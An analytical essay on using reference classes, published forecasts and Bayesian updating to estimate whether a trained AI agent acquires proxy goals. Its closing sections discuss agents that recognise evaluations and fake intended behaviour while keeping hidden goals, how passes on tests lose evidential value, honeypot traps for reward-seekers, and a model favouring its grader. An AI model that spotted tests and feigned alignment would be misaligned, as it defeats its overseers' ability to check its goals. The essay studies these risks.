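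The estimate for evolution depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common choice, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally likely and adds a whole case of each kind instead of half a case. It lowers the estimate for evolution from 0.75 to 0.67 but raises the estimate for the invented class only from 0.17 to 0.18. The 0.75 is also very uncertain, because the same calculation leaves an 18% chance that the true rate is below one half. It's also unclear what the true rate measures. Presumably it is the share of evolutionary histories that end in proxy goals, but we have seen only one history.

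The pooled estimate of 0.33 counts every case equally, so it mostly reflects the sizes of the samples. The invented class supplies 20 of the 25 cases. If it contained 200 agents, 30 of them with proxies, its own rate would still be 15%, but the pooled estimate would fall to 0.17 and the games and evolution would hardly affect it. Averaging the three separate estimates instead would give each class equal weight and produce 0.61, making a proxy goal look likely rather than unlikely.

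### How much evolution can matter

Some people would rather keep all the comparisons and give the poor ones little weight. Pope's rough weights, which gave evolution 4%, show what this does. If we use that figure as a mixture weight, the estimate is

0.04 × (rate from evolution) + 0.96 × (rate from everything else)

Evolution has a weight of 4%, so changing its rate from 0 to 1 raises the estimate by only four percentage points. If everything else gives 0.17, for example, the estimate is 0.16 when evolution's rate is 0, 0.19 when it is 0.75, and 0.20 when it is 1. Two people who accept that weight can disagree completely about whether human goals diverged from what natural selection selected for and still get nearly the same estimate. Changing the weight has a larger effect, since a weight of 50% with a rate of 0.75 would give 0.46.

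Pope offered these weights only as a guide to intuition and didn't propose using them this way. The calculation does show that debate should focus on the rate for human learning within a lifetime, which Pope weighted at 60%. That rate depends on what we count as a failure. It might be 0.9 if we count everyone who would refuse to maximize their own reward, and 0.2 if we count only people whose values have little to do with what they found rewarding. Both figures are invented, but at that weight the gap between them moves the estimate by 42 percentage points, over ten times as much as evolution could.

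### Estimates that people have published

The closest real exercise is Freitas-Groff's set of priors for human extinction by 2070, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. These figures can't be carried over to proxy goals, because an AI could pursue a proxy goal without killing anyone, and people could misuse an AI that had exactly the goal its designers intended. But they show how the choices behind a class affect a real estimate.

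One of the classes is the arrival of a much more intelligent kind of animal. About 67% of the genera of large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 67% if humans are the only member of the class. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and they haven't caused extinctions as far as Freitas-Groff knows. Dividing the same 67% by the four genera of great apes gives 17%, and dividing it by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%.

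Another class is past inventions that might have seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, so k is zero and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) formula, which Freitas-Groff also uses, becomes 0.5/(n + 1). The estimate then depends entirely on the starting assumption and on how many inventions we count. Freitas-Groff counts them individually and by category, and gets estimates from 0.6% to 6.3%. With a list of product defects, the problem is deciding how bad a defect has to be to count. Manufacturers eventually recall about 58% of American car models, but only about 8% for a defect that could kill someone.

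Even after the classes and their rates are settled, the estimate depends heavily on how the rates are averaged. For the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, Freitas-Groff reports an ordinary weighted average of 3.75% across the classes. A geometric average, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, gives 0.03%, lower by a factor of more than 100. The few classes with high rates largely determine the ordinary average, while very low rates pull the geometric average down. The choice of average changes the estimate more than many disputes about which class to use.

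The best-known estimates for goals themselves are judgements rather than calculated frequencies. In the forecast for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in Agent-3.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals written down by the company | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
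| Unintended versions of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or generally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The rows overlap because one agent can have several prominent goals. Each person's column adds up to at least 250%. Kokotajlo's 50% for proxies therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance that Agent-3 has the intended goal, which he put at 15%.

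Since the pursuit of reward would often count as a proxy goal too, we need to combine those two rows. The chance that at least one of them features prominently is at least the larger figure and at most their sum. This gives a range of 50% to 100% for Kokotajlo, 80% to 85% for Larsen, and 50% to 70% for Lifland. Unintended versions of the company's goals might count too, which would raise the upper limits for Larsen and Lifland.

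The three describe themselves as extremely uncertain. They worked from the same description of how Agent-3 was trained, and their document discusses the cheese maze, human evolution and human learning as evidence for proxies, but their estimates differed by 30 points on proxies and 45 on reward.

### Reference-class tennis

Spreads like these make it easy to suspect that people settle on an answer first and then look for a class that supports it. Yudkowsky (2005) made this complaint in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list exchange with the economist Robin Hanson about when AI would arrive, writing that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. He also argued that no past situation was similar enough to forecast from, and that such forecasts need cases that are close to independent draws from the same source. Hanson replied that the research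 article they were discussing didn't require anything so strict.

Yudkowsky later gave a more usable test in a comment rejecting what he called "reference class tennis". He said that forecasting from past cases works well when we have a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other. The game experiments do poorly on this test because a coin-collecting agent and a cheese-seeking mouse resemble each other far more than either resembles the target system, a pretrained agent doing office work. Successive coding models come closer to passing, but human evolution can't pass because it is only one example.

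This complicates Yudkowsky's own use of evolution as the only case we know about. He can still use it to illustrate the causal argument that selection picks whatever mechanism is easiest to produce, which could be right even if the example is unique. But then evolution shouldn't also provide a rate like 0.75.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, attributed part of the problem to loose use of the term "outside view". He found that people had begun applying it to many things besides forecasting from similar past cases, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. He worried that people give these other methods undeserved trust because reference classes have a good reputation.

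Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the phrase "outside view" and name the method they were using. He said he loved reference classes, but he distinguished them from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. In these terms, the record of current coding models is the nearest thing we have to a reference class. Evolution and dog breeding are analogies, so a "0.75" written next to evolution can be mistaken for a statistic.

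A critical review posted under *Taboo "Outside View"* called the proposal to taboo the term too absolute. The reviewer pointed out that people misuse the word "truth" as well, and thought it would be enough to ask them what they mean. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo thought the reviewer's more moderate version sensible but stood by his own. For proxy goals, the moderate version seems sufficient, provided that anyone who quotes a base rate also says which cases were counted.

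Freitas-Groff concedes that there is a lot of room for reference-class tennis, but thinks a class should start a conversation rather than end it. For example, of the classes in the collection, only the fate of large animals after humans arrived gives a chance of extinction well above one half. Someone with an estimate that high can be asked why AI would resemble humans meeting mammoths more than it resembles earlier inventions. In the worked example, anyone whose estimate is above 0.5 has to rely on the games or on evolution, and anyone near 0.17 has to believe that ordinary training produces many successes that nobody records. People can investigate both of those beliefs, which they can't do with a bare intuition.

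Forecasting research gives some further support. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training course of less than an hour in four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The course improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group, measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that similar training, which encouraged people to use reference classes, was one of three things that made forecasts more accurate.

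The tennis objection applies to those tournaments too, since any coup or election belongs to many classes, yet the forecasters still improved. Their training also taught other habits, such as averaging several estimates, so we can't credit reference classes with all of the improvement. The forecasters also had a long record of past coups and elections to draw on, and the events they predicted resolved soon enough to be scored. Nobody has scored a forecast about the goals of an agent like the target system.

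The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimating a probability from a reference class fails when the event is too different from everything before it. Insurers who use different sets of past accidents might disagree by a tolerable 20%. Geopolitical events are harder, and human extinction caused by AI is, according to the essay, so far from any precedent that no class can be used to estimate its probability, which leaves the choice of class to the analyst's intuition. In a 2022 tournament on such risks, AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert still gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%.

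The essay adds that a good track record wouldn't help. If one forecaster always knew the true probability and another gave the same forecasts but never went below 1%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, that the first was better.

This part of the argument doesn't apply to proxy goals, because the competing estimates aren't tiny. A randomly chosen agent is 5.4 times as likely to have a proxy goal if the true rate is 0.90 as it is if the rate is 0.17. If two independent agents both had proxy goals, that would favour the higher rate by 29 to 1. A handful of suitable agents could settle most of the disagreement if we could check their goals reliably.

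### Whether direct evidence makes the class irrelevant

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* holds that direct evidence about trained AIs has already made broad classes irrelevant, as evidence about a war in progress does for averages of past wars. The essay's author gives an example of a class that failed. In 2015 it seemed very likely that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have goals that were easy to observe, because intelligence and goals go together in animals. Chatbots then held intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing anything. (The example is less convincing for agents trained to finish long tasks, which do behave as if they have goals.)

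How much direct evidence can do depends on its strength and on where we start. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a proxy goal:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | proxy goal) / P(evidence | intended goal)

Suppose researchers test the finished target system and see behaviour that is nine times as likely under the intended goal as under a proxy goal (nine is an invented figure). This evidence divides the odds of a proxy goal by nine. An estimate of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a proxy, which become even, so the estimate falls to 0.50. An estimate of 0.17 means odds of 1 to 5, which become 1 to 45, so the estimate falls to about 0.02. The table also shows the effect of evidence that is 100 times as likely under the intended goal.

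| Starting class | Before testing | Evidence 9 times likelier | Evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game experiments | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Human evolution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| All three pooled | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Invented sample | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

With evidence of strength nine, the choice of class can still change the estimate from an even chance to a remote possibility. At strength 100, all the estimates are low. Someone deciding whether to use the system for routine work might not care which class they came from, but someone deciding whether to let it run a power grid probably would, because 8% is about 40 times 0.2%. For the estimates from the games and the invented sample to be within one percentage point of each other, the evidence would have to be nearly 900 times more likely under the intended goal than under a proxy goal.

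Direct evidence can in principle outweigh the choice of reference class. The comparison with a war in progress is fair once the target system exists and people can test it. Until then, experiments on current models only supply another reference class. If we set a low prior because those experiments show good behaviour, we can't use the same experiments to lower it again.

It is harder to say whether good behaviour in tests justifies a likelihood ratio of nine, or even two. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the case for concern without mentioning evolution, arguing that a good score in training doesn't show how a system will behave in new situations. If a test closely resembles training, good behaviour is as likely under a proxy goal as under the intended one. The likelihood ratio is then one, and the estimate doesn't move however many times the test is run.

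Tests that separate the two goals are better, but a capable system might recognize them. In Kokotajlo's account, an agent that understands its situation may learn to behave as its trainers want while its actual goals stay the same. If an agent with the intended goal passes a test 99% of the time and one with a proxy goal passes only 11% of the time, a pass is nine times as likely under the intended goal. But if the agent with a proxy goal usually spots the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely under the intended goal, and it lowers an estimated probability of a proxy goal from 0.90 to 0.89.

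Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help either, because an agent that has learned to recognize one kind of test will probably recognize the next test of that kind, so the second pass adds very little evidence. If an agent with a proxy goal instead had an independent 11% chance of passing each time, two passes would be 81 times more likely under the intended goal than under the proxy.

Testing can still help, because not every proxy goal gives an agent a reason to pretend. Kokotajlo notes that an agent that wants reward should be fairly easy to catch. Its developers can set a trap in which an obviously forbidden action earns a high reward, and an agent that only wants reward should take that action. An agent whose goal lies beyond training has a reason to avoid it. Avoiding the forbidden action is therefore strong evidence against the first kind of goal but weak evidence against the second,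 and a single ratio for "good behaviour" can't reflect this difference.

More optimistic people can reply that nobody has shown the target system would pretend, and that assuming it would pass every test makes the worry impossible to refute. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who treats all good behaviour as worthless evidence. It is weaker against someone who asks how often an agent with a proxy goal would pass a particular test, because researchers can study this by deliberately training models with known proxy goals and testing them.

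Some direct evidence points towards a proxy goal. For example, Højmark and colleagues found that training made o3 favour its grader more. If the target system showed a similar result, and that result were nine times as likely under a proxy goal as under the intended goal, an estimate of 0.17 would rise to 0.64.
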